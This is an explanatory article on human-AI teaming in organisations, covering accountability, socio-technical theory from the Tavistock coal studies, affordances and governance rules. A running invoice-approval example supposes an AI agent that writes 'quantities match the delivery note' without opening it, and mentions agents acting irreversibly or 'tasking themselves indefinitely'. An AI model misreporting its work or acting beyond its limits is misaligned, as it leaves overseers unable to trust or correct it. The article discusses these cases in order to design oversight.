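# Human-AI teaming in organisations: roles, accountability and socio-technical design

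## What changes when an AI system takes on part of an organisation's work

Human-AI teaming is work in which people and AI systems depend on each other's contributions and serve a common goal. Researchers disagree about how much an AI system has to contribute for the work to count as teaming, but the practical questions arise either way, as soon as an organisation gives software a task that a person used to do. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, trace the study of human-AI teaming to human-computer interaction, social psychology, sociology and organisational studies, among others.

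Most of the questions come up even in a routine task like approving an invoice. Suppose a company receives a few hundred supplier invoices a week. A clerk used to compare each one with the purchase order and delivery note, assign it to a budget and pass it to a manager to sign. Now an AI system does the clerk's part by searching the purchasing records for the matching order, drafting an approval with a sentence or two of reasons and putting it in the manager's queue. The manager signs one of these approvals, and some weeks later the company discovers that it paid for 400 chairs but received 40.

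In the plain sense, the AI system did the work, although someone in the company set it up and an outside firm probably built it. The manager approved it, but may have read only the draft's summary and assumed that the draft had already been checked against the delivery note. It is harder to say who answers for the error. The clerk who would once have had to explain it has moved to other work, and the manager can truthfully say that nobody told them this check was now their job.

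### Roles, responsibility and accountability

A role is the set of tasks and expectations that goes with a position, whoever holds it. Role clarity is how well people know what others expect of them and what they may expect of others; its opposite is role ambiguity. Under the old routine, the manager's signature only authorised the spending, because the clerk was responsible for comparing the documents. Nobody rewrote the manager's job description when the organisation introduced the AI system, so either the manager is now responsible for the comparison as well, or no person is.

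Unclear roles are common even without AI. The polling company Gallup tracks them among US employees, and Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, reported that clarity of expectations was declining and urged better communication and manager support where employers bring in AI. The decline is across the whole workforce and could have many causes, so it does not show that AI is to blame. Gallup nevertheless advises leaders to define how employees should use AI, what outcomes matter and where human judgement remains essential, but nobody has defined these things for the manager with the invoices.

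In everyday speech, people often blur two meanings of responsibility. One is having a task or duty, as when a clerk is responsible for comparing documents. The other is rightly deserving credit or blame for an outcome. A person can have one without the other, as when colleagues blame a manager for neglecting a task that the manager had no reason to think was theirs.

Accountability is narrower than either. The definition that best suits the invoice case comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who wrote it with the institutions of the European Union in mind. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the company, the manager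 is the actor and the finance director or an auditor is the forum. The account is the manager's explanation of why they signed, and the consequences might range from a reprimand to losing the authority to approve payments.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the last element belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from supplying information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An auditor who finds the overpayment, for example, can usually only report it to people with the power to act.

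A complete log of every step the software took is not enough for accountability. It gives a forum material to work with, but Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition, since openness does not by itself involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. The AI system also does not fit easily into the actor's place. It can produce text that looks like an explanation, but it bears no consequences if the verdict is bad. The company can change its instructions or switch it off, which repairs the process without holding anyone to account. The actor therefore has to be the manager, the department, the company or the firm that supplied the software, and the company needs to settle which before something goes wrong.

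Companies also use "accountability" more loosely. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call an actor to account. A company that promises "accountable AI" may mean only the virtue, but it also needs the mechanism.

### Rules for people, applied to agents

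The company in the example requires a manager's signature before it pays any invoice above a certain sum. This is a governance protocol, a rule or routine that sets who may decide, who must check, what the organisation records and who answers for the result. It worked tolerably well with a clerk, partly because a clerk could prepare only so many invoices in a day. Nobody wrote this down, but it limited how many invoices reached the manager.

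Whether the same rule still works depends on what the technology lets a particular user do in a particular setting. Researchers call these possibilities affordances, as distinct from the technology's features. A manager who receives ten drafts a day and can open the warehouse records can check each draft. Another manager may have identical software but receive two hundred drafts on a phone, with an "approve" button and no access to the records, and can do little except sign them. Fit is the degree to which a protocol can work, given what the AI and the people around it can and cannot do, and the signature rule fits the first manager's situation much better than the second's. Researchers in the socio-technical tradition, who treat people, their organisation and their technology as parts of one work system, call for joint optimisation, meaning that the social and technical sides should be developed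 together.

Older invoice software raised fewer of these difficulties. A program might compare two totals under a fixed rule and reject any mismatch, so the company could list in advance everything the program would do. An AI agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions in other software towards a goal someone has set. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that agents differ in kind from earlier AI because their behaviour is open-ended, and they identify three places where this creates uncertainty.

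The first uncertainty is the agent's course of action, because an agent chooses its steps and revises them as it goes. If the delivery note is missing, it might search the warehouse's mailbox or infer the delivery from an earlier order, and the manager cannot know beforehand which it will do. The second is the output. Agents write fluently whether or not the evidence is good, so the sentence "quantities match the delivery note" reads the same whether or not the agent opened the note. The third is the agent's stability over time. The supplier may update the underlying model, or someone may change the agent's instructions or its access to company systems, so an agent that the manager learned to rely on in March may treat invoices differently in June. Lou and colleagues argue conceptually and do not measure how often any of this happens, but each uncertainty concerns something a person would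 need to know before signing.

### Three arrangements

How much the uncertainty matters depends on where the company places a person in the process.

| Arrangement | In the invoice case | When a person decides | What that person would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses a tool | The clerk asks an AI system to summarise an invoice, then compares the documents and writes the approval | At every step | Their own work, including their reliance on the summary |
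| A person reviews an agent's work | The agent compares the documents and drafts the approval; the manager signs or sends it back | Once, at the end | Why they accepted the draft |
| An agent acts unless someone stops it | The agent approves and pays; the manager sees a weekly list and can block a supplier | When setting the limits, and when something looks wrong | Why they set those limits and how they watched |

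In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Martin Gonzalez, who leads research on AI in organisations at Google DeepMind, describes the two ends of this range. Simpler systems keep the user involved in the input, processing and output. With highly capable agents, the user sets the goal and may choose to manage particular steps, such as economic transactions. For example, a company could reasonably require a signature to pay an invoice and leave the rest to the agent.

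When a clerk uses AI as a tool, most of the usual questions about the clerk's work still apply. When an AI agent pays invoices unless someone stops it, nobody decides to pay a particular invoice, so it makes little sense to ask the manager why they approved it. Those holding the company to account would have to ask who set the agent's spending limit, what they knew about the agent when they set it, and whether anyone had the time and the means to intervene. Review by a manager falls between these two arrangements. Formally, a person decides every case, but if the manager signs whatever arrives, the company is in practice running an agent that acts unless stopped.

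Many companies will mix the arrangements, for instance by letting an agent pay small invoices but requiring a person's signature on large ones. Some organisations now give an agent a name and a place on the organisational chart, but managers cannot tell from its title which arrangement applies or whether they need to check its work.

### How far organisations have gone

AI use at work is widespread but mostly light. Gallup found that in the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US employees used AI in their role, 30% used it at least a few times a week and 15% used it daily (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). In a national tracker, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*).

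Surveys that count businesses give lower figures. In December, *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Census Bureau survey results showing that a quarter of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI is above 60%. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses data from the same survey for the preceding winter, puts adoption at 18% of firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, and that only 10% of those used it extensively.

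Some estimates of AI use are much higher. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives in which about 78% of US firms reported using at least one AI technology. It attributes the differences between estimates partly to the questions asked, because an executive asked about any AI use anywhere in the firm will say yes more often than a respondent asked about a specific function.

Figures on agents are scarcer, and the most detailed official ones are getting old. For *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses between February and May 2025. Of the businesses already using AI, 7% used agents. Among the same group, 84% reported at least some human checking of AI output, 67% reported a significant amount and 2% reported none. The answers came from whoever oversaw technology in the business, so they describe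 what that person believed happened and miss any AI that staff used without permission.

More recent surveys of workers point to growth from a small base. *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, takes its title from the main finding of a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. Delegating a task is not the same as letting an agent act alone, however, and a worker who delegates a first draft and then rewrites it is still close to using a tool. In Gallup's second-quarter survey, 16% of AI users said they used it for automation, against 51% for writing and editing, according to Kemp. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) similarly concludes from a Census household survey that much workplace use does not seem to involve building autonomous agents. Even so, *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of regular AI users by the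 consultancy BCG, found that the integration of agents into workflows had more than doubled since 2025.

On these figures, most people who work with AI use it as a tool, and the manager reviewing an agent's drafts belongs to a growing minority. In Britain, 55% of employees report using AI, compared with 35% of businesses. The ONS suggests that some employees may be using AI tools independently, although its figure for employees also includes the self-employed and use for education. Whatever the arrangement, a company cannot write a sensible protocol for AI use it does not know about. Employees can be uninformed too. Kemp reports that one in five US employees could not tell Gallup whether their organisation had integrated AI.

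### Why the kinds of evidence need separate treatment

Adoption figures don't show whether the manager's check works or who would be blamed for the chairs, and no single method can answer both questions. Theory helps identify which mismatches between rules and technology to look for, but not how often they occur. Experiments can identify causes, as Yasseri and colleagues explain. They describe one in which people played a repeated cooperation game with a human or a bot and received true or false information about which it was. Bots drew more cooperation from their partners, but lost that advantage when players learned they were bots. The researchers could distinguish the effect of the partner from the effect of the label only because they varied the two separately. However, players in such a game don't face an auditor or risk losing their jobs. Observers inside a working organisation can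 study people who do, though they will struggle to separate the agent's effect from everything else that changed in the same months. Incident reports describe real failures and sometimes record who was blamed, but they cover only failures that came to light, often in the words of a party with something to protect. Laws, standards and company rules set out who ought to check and who ought to be accountable, but finding out whether the manager actually opens the delivery note requires observation.

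## Socio-technical theory: designing work and technology together

Socio-technical theory began with observations of British coal mines in the late 1940s by researchers from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, which therapists and social researchers had founded in London in 1946. Coal was then the country's main source of power, and the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that productivity had not kept pace with mechanisation, that absenteeism averaged 20% and that miners were leaving in large numbers for factory jobs.

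### The longwall studies

Eric Trist, a social scientist at the institute, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner who held a fellowship there, published the founding article in *Human Relations* in 1951. *Sociotechnical Systems*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises the article as describing how a new technology broke up the social structure of the workers who should have benefited from it.

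Before mechanisation, miners worked the coal face in small groups that largely ran themselves. Each group was responsible for the whole cycle of work, so men who did one step badly had to deal with the consequences in the next.

Machinery made it possible to work a much longer face, the "longwall", and managers divided the cycle between shifts. One shift cut under the coal, drilled it and broke it up with explosives. The next shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof. A third moved the conveyor forward and enlarged the tunnels so that cutting could start again. Each man now had a single task, and nobody at the face was responsible for the whole cycle. Supervisors had to coordinate it from outside and, by Trist's account, became coercive.

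The 1951 article left out the discovery that had drawn its authors to the subject. In the new Haighmoor seam at Bamforth's old colliery in South Yorkshire, miners had returned to self-managing groups while keeping the modern machinery. They swapped roles and shifts among themselves, and Trist found high output, few accidents and little absence. The area's general manager had designed the technical layout, and the men had proposed how to staff it. The coal board's regional managers stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print because they feared losing control to autonomous groups. Without this example, the article could describe the longwall's effects on miners but could not offer a better way to organise mechanised mining.

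The better evidence came later, from the Durham coalfield. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision by Trist, Higgin and colleagues of two chapters from their 1963 book, compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one team, rotated between tasks and shifts, and divided their pay equally.

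| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on work outside the planned cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Separate items to settle when working out pay | 170 | 7 |

Most of the extra work on the conventional face was work that one group made for another. The men who shovelled coal left an average of 11% of it behind, and the men who moved the conveyor had to clear it before they could start. The conveyor movers had little reason to complain, because management paid them extra for it. Trist and colleagues called this "made work", and it can occur in offices too. When an AI system drafts invoice approvals in seconds, a manager still has to check each one. A count of finished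 drafts omits that time, which makes the system look more productive than it is.

The comparison has limits, most of which Trist and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only two faces. The composite face had thicker coal and a better haulage system, so they adjusted the output figures, and they claim to have established the direction of the difference but not necessarily its size. The composite team also had a different pay system and had chosen its own members, either of which could account for part of the gap. Trist's later summary simplifies the original comparison, reporting that composite output was 25% higher than on a face "similar in every respect".

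Roles on the conventional face were clear. Every man knew his task, his shift and his rate of pay, but the cycle still fell behind because none of these roles included responsibility for the whole cycle. A comparison of two composite teams in the same pit supports the same conclusion. In one team, each man settled into a particular job and place, while in the other the men moved around freely. The second team consistently extracted 2 to 3% more of the available coal. When conditions worsened, single-day absences doubled in the first team and barely changed in the second. A company can therefore write a precise job description for everyone who handles an invoice, and for the AI system as well, and still have nobody responsible for making sure the invoice is paid.

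### Joint optimisation

Since both coal faces in the first comparison used the same cutting technology, the technology cannot have determined how the men organised their work. According to Trist, most companies assumed that it did. Engineers designed whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, and management tried to compensate workers afterwards with better pay or friendlier supervision. Joint optimisation means designing the social and technical systems together, so that neither is perfected in a way that harms the other.

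The theory recommends designing work and technology together because the value of each depends on the other. A company that first chooses the best machine and then organises people around it can miss a better combination, in which a slightly worse machine allows a much better way of working. Suppose one AI system drafts two hundred invoice approvals a day, and another drafts eighty but attaches the delivery note and the warehouse's count to each. The first is better software if the company counts drafts, but the second may well lead to fewer wrong payments because a manager can check its work.

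Joint optimisation also had a moral purpose. Enid Mumford explains in *Socio-Technical Design* that practitioners wanted to make work more humane and democratic, and to give social and technical needs equal weight wherever possible. Mumford, a professor at Manchester, used the approach herself to help companies introduce computer systems. The coal figures suggest that better jobs and higher output can go together, but neither the figures nor the idea of joint optimisation provides a rule for trading one against the other when they conflict.

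Successful experiments often failed to spread, partly because they required managers to give up power. In Ahmedabad, India, weavers in a large textile company took up group working with great success, but a local union leader told Trist that other mill owners did not want to share control. Mumford adds that companies took an interest in the 1970s, when they were short of workers, and lost it in the 1980s, when they wanted to cut costs. Danish experience suggested that redesigning work together was extremely difficult while a company was laying people off. This is a problem for any company that introduces AI to cut staff, because the clerks who know best how invoices go wrong would have little reason to help.

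### Cherns's principles in an office

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned the approach into a list of design principles in 1976 and revised it in 1987. Several of the principles apply directly to who does what when people share a task with AI. The invoice case, in which a company paid for 400 chairs and received 40, violates nearly all of these.

Cherns called the first of these "minimal critical specification", meaning that designers should specify only what is essential. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* justifies this as a way to keep options open for future job-holders and unforeseen events. For invoices, the essentials are that the company pays only for goods someone has counted and that everyone knows who does the comparison. The manager can choose the order in which to open the documents.

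The principle needs care when an AI agent does part of the work. Cherns was writing about people, who could use their freedom sensibly because they knew the job and would have to live with the results. An agent also fills in whatever its instructions leave open, but it may do so by assuming from an old order that the goods were delivered. The company might therefore have to give the agent more detailed instructions than it gave the clerk, such as to stop whenever the delivery note is missing. It could still leave the manager free to decide how to investigate.

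Another principle is to deal with problems as close as possible to where they arise. Cherns called a departure from what should happen a "variance", and he wanted the group that first meets one to control it. The shortage of chairs could first have been noticed at the loading bay. A warehouse worker who counts 40 chairs against an order for 400 should be able to put the invoice on hold immediately. Many companies would respond to the overpayment by adding a second signature above the manager's, which moves the check even further from the loading bay. *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking* (Davis, Challenger and colleagues, 2014) cites research that links letting employees solve problems at source with higher productivity, motivation and well-being.

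Cherns also argued that a boundary between groups belongs where the work naturally changes, and that it should not stop people on either side from sharing what they know. Information, he added, should go first to the people who need it to act. The agent in the invoice case can read both the purchasing and the warehouse records, so in one sense it removes an old boundary between departments. However, it passes on only a sentence or two, which creates a new boundary between the manager and the evidence. It would help to attach the delivery note to the draft, and to send reports of wrong payments to the manager the same day, before they reach the finance director in a monthly summary.

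The 1976 list, as Mumford gives it, has no principle about authority. The revised principles add one called "power and authority", according to Morita's (森田, 2007) Japanese history of how the principles developed, *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義*. Under this principle, people who carry a responsibility should also control the resources they need to meet it. Mumford similarly distinguishes groups that have authority to decide but lack the means, such as a good information system, from groups that have both.

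The manager with the invoices has the weaker kind of authority. They can reject any draft, but they can't see the warehouse records, change the agent's instructions or limit how many drafts arrive. If the finance director wants to hold the manager to account for wrong payments, the manager needs those powers. Otherwise, the director should question whoever has them.

Finally, Cherns thought a work group should have more skills than its daily routine requires, so that it can adapt when something changes. On the composite coal face, this meant miners could take over each other's tasks. In the office, it is a reason to keep some people in practice at comparing invoices by hand, because once the last of them leaves, nobody at the company can tell when the agent is getting it wrong.

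### Revising the theory for AI

Cherns thought a design was never finished, so a company has to keep reviewing it, a principle he called "incompletion". This is more pressing with AI agents, because a supplier's update can change them. Sharon Parker of Curtin University and colleagues have revised the theory around continuous change, and call their version co-evolving sociotechnical systems.

*Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration*, UNSW BusinessThink's summary of a paper, describes two additions to the socio-technical theory that came from the coal mines. The first is time. People adapt to the technology while the technology adapts to data about what people do, so a company can't install a system, train the staff and consider the job done. The second is a wider range of levels, from individual workers through teams and organisations to government regulation.

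An example from policing shows how the first addition works. Software used past crime records to predict where crime would occur, police went to those places, and crime there fell. Because of the lower figures, the software stopped rating those places as high risk, so officers went elsewhere and crime rose again. The developers did not understand how officers used the predictions, and the officers did not realise that their patrols were changing the data. Something similar could happen with invoices if the agent learned from past approvals. If a manager approved drafts without reading them, the agent would learn to treat those drafts as correct.

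Parker and colleagues also doubt that explaining how the software works will be enough to keep people in control. Parker argues that transparency "will become increasingly impossible" as systems learn for themselves, and that organisations should build systems that support human oversight. In the invoice case, the manager would get the delivery note and a way to stop the payment, which are more useful than a description of the model.

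Others have extended the theory by adding principles. STS Roundtable's *STS Principles for the temporary sociotechnical system* (2026), a handout from a panel discussion in June, adapts twelve principles that Ang, Sankaran and Liu proposed for human-robot teams. It marks four as established, including joint optimisation, and eight as new. The new ones include transparency, a goal that Parker thinks is becoming unattainable, and "adaptive autonomy", under which people and machines adjust in real time how much each does alone.

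Adaptive autonomy could make good use of a manager's attention, for example by letting the agent handle routine invoices and pass more of them to the manager when a supplier is new. It could also make accountability harder. If the division of work shifts from hour to hour, an auditor needs a record of who was supposed to be checking when the company paid for the chairs. Accountability appears in the handout only as one item under ethics, and none of the twelve principles is about giving authority to the people who must answer for the result.

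*Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* starts from joint optimisation and proposes a framework for human authority over AI systems. Its example, an autonomous mine, is a scenario rather than a trial, as are the examples in much of this literature. The revisions to socio-technical theory, like Thomas Herrmann's patterns for embedding AI in organisations, are mostly proposals about what to design for. They are not yet supported by evidence as strong as the comparison of the two coal faces.

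### Tool, counterpart or teammate

Researchers disagree about where an AI agent belongs in a work system. The choice affects where they look when something goes wrong.

In *“Collaborating” with AI*, Anthony, Bechky and Fayard review how research has treated technology at work, usually as either a tool that people use or a medium through which they deal with each other. A researcher who saw the invoice agent as a tool would study how the manager uses it, while one who saw it as a medium would study how well its summaries carry information from the warehouse to the manager. Anthony, Bechky and Fayard propose a third view, of AI as a "counterpart" within a system that also includes the people who design and install it.

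Their reason is that AI has features that are hard to fit into the older views. NYU Stern's *“Collaborating” with AI*, a summary of the paper, lists these as constant change, invisibility and inscrutability. If a supplier's update causes the agent to stop opening delivery notes, a researcher who watches only the manager will conclude that the manager is careless. Studying the whole system gives the researcher a chance of finding the update. Such research takes a long time, however, because Anthony, Bechky and Fayard recommend closely observing all the groups involved.

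Richter and Schwabe (2025) go further than calling AI a "counterpart" and argue in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?* that it can count as a team member. They acknowledge that traditional definitions of a team require shared understanding and common goals, and that AI has no consciousness, intentions or inherent grasp of goals. But in their view, teamwork depends on people and AI making complementary contributions to a joint result, and mutual understanding is not essential. They add that people tend to treat software as if it had intentions, and that this often makes it easier to work with.

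Their main example is brainstorming, where software agents have successfully contributed ideas alongside people. They also report that people who had such an agent contributed less themselves. Brainstorming is a favourable case for their argument because it needs many ideas and a bad one does little harm. An approval for 400 chairs is different because the manager relies on it being true.

Contributing to a joint result is also a weak test of team membership, since the warehouse's barcode scanner would pass it. The 41 coal miners on the composite face were also jointly responsible for everything. This worked partly because they shared one pay packet, so each man lost money when the cycle fell behind. An AI agent can take over some of the tasks, but it can't share the loss, so calling it a team member may lead people to expect mutual responsibility that it can't provide. Experimenters have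 also used "team" for quite different arrangements of work.

In *Applications of AI in sociotechnical work systems*, information systems researcher Steven Alter (2024) treats AI as partial automation. He gives the example of a company that uses two programs to hire staff, one to communicate with applicants and the other to rank them. Alter lists the hiring manager, the interviewers and the applicants as participants in the system, and both programs as technology. He argues that the same questions apply to each program, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

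Alter offers a range of six roles for software instead of a single label. At one end, the software monitors the work, and at the other it carries out activities by itself. Roles in between include providing information and producing results together with people. A company can choose a different role for each part of a job. The invoice agent could provide information by fetching the delivery note, work jointly with the manager on the approval, and have no part in releasing the money. The manager learns far more about what to check from these roles than from the word "teammate". Alter uses "responsibilities" to mean the tasks that people delegate to an agent, not blame.

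Alter's scheme is weaker when a system runs without people. He does not class a fully automated system as socio-technical, because no human takes part in its activities, although people still install and maintain it. That leaves out the people who set the spending limit of an agent that pays invoices by itself. Alter's separate model of how systems develop over time covers them, but the counterpart view includes them from the start. Alter's list of roles is the most useful of these approaches for deciding who does which task, but the wider view taken by Anthony, Bechky and Fayard is better for tracing an error to its source.

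### Whether the theory predicts anything

The most common objection to socio-technical theory is that the term "socio-technical" has become too loose to be useful. Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) are reviewing how researchers apply it to AI in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, starting from a search that returned 1,525 articles. Some researchers use it for the relationship between technology and the people involved, others for technology and values, and others for technology and institutions. Some use it mainly to make a technical product look responsible, for example by adding a checklist of social concerns at the end. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the term has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Their findings are preliminary, and they don't report how many articles fall into each group, so it is unclear how common the hollow uses are.

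Accounts of how socio-technical theory began differ. Mehrotra and colleagues write that mine owners hired the Tavistock researchers to find out why miners were rejecting new machinery. In Trist's account, the crucial discovery was that miners had found a better way to work with the machinery, which their managers wanted kept quiet. A company that has the first account in mind will probably look for ways to make its staff accept AI, whereas the second would lead it to ask them how the work should be organised.

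Davis and colleagues, who support the approach, also complain that researchers have focused too narrowly on new technology, and they call for more work that identifies risks in advance. They describe any organisation under six headings: goals, people, technology, buildings and infrastructure, culture, and processes. They use these headings to analyse the 1989 disaster at the Hillsborough football stadium, where they find a preoccupation with hooliganism, poor communication between agencies, failing radios and an outdated ground. A different method of accident analysis reached broadly similar conclusions. However, both analyses began with a known disaster, and it is much easier to identify contributing factors once the outcome is known.

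Trist reports that in the 1970s he and colleagues helped to set up a self-managing group in an American coal mine, with good results for safety and productivity. When they tried to extend the arrangement to the whole mine, other miners resented the group's privileges and the dispute split the union. Neither the researchers nor the committee of managers and union members had foreseen this, although socio-technical theory is about relations between groups of workers.

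These criticisms are fair when applied to the general claim that people and technology affect each other, because it is hard to imagine that claim being false. They have less force against the specific claims, which the evidence could have contradicted. Before comparing the coal faces, Trist and colleagues stated that, to support their hypothesis, the composite team had to outperform the conventional one, and the team that rotated freely had to outperform the one that had drifted back towards fixed jobs.

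Cherns's principles can produce similar claims about AI. If problems are best handled where they arise, then letting warehouse staff put an invoice on hold should prevent more wrong payments than adding a second signature. If authority without means is useless, then managers who can't open the delivery records should let through nearly as many planted errors as a company with no review would. A company could test both claims in a few months, and either could turn out to be wrong.

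Such tests are only informative if the company judges the match between the social and technical sides separately from results. Trist wrote that performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the two sides match. If a researcher infers a good match from good performance, no result can disprove the theory. The conditions for a good match have to be ones that someone can check beforehand, such as how many drafts reach the manager in a day, which records the manager can open, and whether the manager has the power to stop a payment.

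## How governance rules can fit or misfit what AI makes possible

How well a rule fits an AI system depends on the system's affordances, a term the psychologist James J. Gibson coined to describe how animals perceive their surroundings.

### From seats and postboxes to software

In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), Gibson defined affordances as what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same ledge can be a seat for an adult and too high for a child to sit on. Whether a ledge is a seat therefore depends on the sitter as well as the ledge. Gibson did not think this made affordances a matter of opinion, since a ledge of the right height affords sitting even when nobody wants to sit.

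Two of Gibson's other examples apply well to offices. A postbox affords posting a letter only to someone who can write and whose community has a postal system. Similarly, an "approve" button depends on a company rule that treats a click as a decision, and a "reject" button is of little use if nobody deals with rejected invoices. In the other example, someone walks into a closed glass door because they can't see the glass and mistake it for an open doorway. Gibson remarks that a little dirt on the glass would have prevented the injury. Gaver, who worked on interface design at a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, applied the point to technology in 1991. Affordances that people can perceive lead directly to action, while hidden and false ones lead to mistakes.

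Information systems researchers took up the idea to explain how software contributes to what happens in an organisation without claiming that it determines the outcome. *A Foundation for the Study of IT Effects* (Markus and Silver, 2008) proposed three concepts for this. The technical object is the software itself, its functional affordances are what it allows a particular group of users to do, and its symbolic expressions are what it communicates to them. For example, a green tick on the screen beside a draft approval may mean only that the agent found some document from the supplier, but many managers would take it to mean that someone had counted the goods.

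Majchrzak and Markus (2012), in *Technology Affordances and Constraints in Management Information Systems (MIS)*, pair affordances with constraints, which are the ways a technology can hold someone back from a goal. Both depend on the user as well as the technology. This helps to explain why people often ignore useful functions of a system and use others in ways the designers never intended. For example, some people email a colleague at the next desk to have a written record. Paul Leonardi argued from a case in car design that people who see a technology as a constraint tend to change the technology, while people who see new possibilities in it tend to change their routines. A finance director who notices that drafts now take seconds may abolish the clerk's post, which also removes a check that was never in the written rules.

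*Affordances in HCI* argues that many current uses of "affordance" in human-computer interaction research are incompatible with Gibson's original meaning. It proposes treating technology affordances as a relation between a person, the cultural means they act with and their environment. This broader definition suits governance better, because company rules partly determine what people can do at work.

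### The same system in different roles

A protocol that refers only to "users" of an invoice agent overlooks differences in what people can do with it. A manager can use the agent to clear the queue quickly. The administrator who maintains it can change how it treats every invoice by editing one line of its instructions, and so can affect far more payments than the manager, whose name is on the approvals. An auditor can reconstruct a payment if the company kept the right records, and a dishonest supplier may discover which wording gets an invoice through.

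Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers about the AI systems they used. Six were doctors who made the final decision after software suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies. Five worked in banks where an automated system approved or refused loans and staff passed the decision on to customers. The other five used software that scheduled shifts or made recommendations that had become the expected course of action. All three groups wanted explanations: the doctors to verify a suggestion, the bank staff to answer a customer, and the last group to challenge patterns in how the software directed their work.

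Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to an AI system. Each arrangement in their sample came from a different line of work, so the interviews can't separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of being a doctor or a banker. They do show that a protocol requiring "explanations" is too vague unless it specifies who needs to explain what to whom.

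A review of 37 studies by Yeh, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *AI as Teammate in Human–AI Collaboration*, supports the wider point that what AI offers people depends on more than its capability. It compared the studies by whether they positioned the AI as a tool or a partner, and by how many people and AI systems worked together. Cognitive affordances, which concern thinking and problem-solving, appeared whether the AI was a tool or a partner. Affective affordances, which concern feelings and relationships, were more prominent when the AI was a partner in a distributed setting. If the pattern holds for the invoice agent, presenting it as a colleague would do more to change how the manager feels about it than to help the manager find errors. However, the review can only show where researchers reported an affordance, and few of them will have looked for every kind.

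### Five affordances of AI agents

Many ordinary management practices also work for agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, recommends extending familiar ones, such as giving each role only the permissions it needs and keeping records for auditors. Other practices fail because they assume something that is true of people but not of agents. Five affordances account for most of the problems in the invoice case.

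The most obvious misfit is in speed and volume. *Risks and Controls* warns that a failure can spread through a system faster than anyone can intervene, and that oversight which relies on people passing problems upwards gets overloaded. Now that the clerk's pace no longer limits the queue, the protocol has to state how many drafts one approver may receive in a day and what happens to the rest. Without a limit, the manager copes by reading less of each draft. Holding back the surplus is clumsy and will annoy suppliers, but it lets everyone see that the process has run out of capacity.

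Agents can also act in other systems, so one with permission to change records can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's mistake does no damage until somebody acts on it. The governance practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worried most about irreversible harm, such as a deleted database, and one insisted on human validation before an agent changes machinery settings. A useful protocol would therefore sort an agent's actions by whether the company can undo them. The company can delete a bad draft but may never recover a payment. Separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both initiate and approve a consequential action, means that an agent that drafts approvals should not have permission to release money. Giving that permission to another agent would be a poor safeguard if both run on the same model, since they could misread a delivery note in the same way.

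Taking the initiative is harder to regulate because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out, how a step should be governed depends on the steps before it. Updating a supplier's bank details and approving an invoice are both routine, but updating the details because of an unexpected email and then approving that supplier's largest invoice is how a common kind of fraud works. A list of permitted actions would allow both steps, so the protocol also needs rules about sequences, such as blocking payment after any change of bank details until someone has telephoned the supplier.

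The timing of the check matters too. Lou and colleagues note that an agent's early steps can commit it to choices that narrow its later options. A manager who sees only the finished draft reviews it after the agent has already inferred the delivery from an old order. It would be better to involve someone when the agent departs from its usual process, and to name a person who can switch it off. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability* feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no such person in charge.

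Fluent output that hides errors is like Gibson's glass door, which people mistake for an open doorway. Lou and colleagues add that people treat fluency as a sign of competence. Asking the agent how confident it is would help only a little, because the same agent produces both the answer and the draft. The protocol should require evidence that the agent did not write, such as the delivery note itself. It could also require a record, kept by ordinary software, of whether the agent opened the note, so that a missing record would alert people to a possible error.

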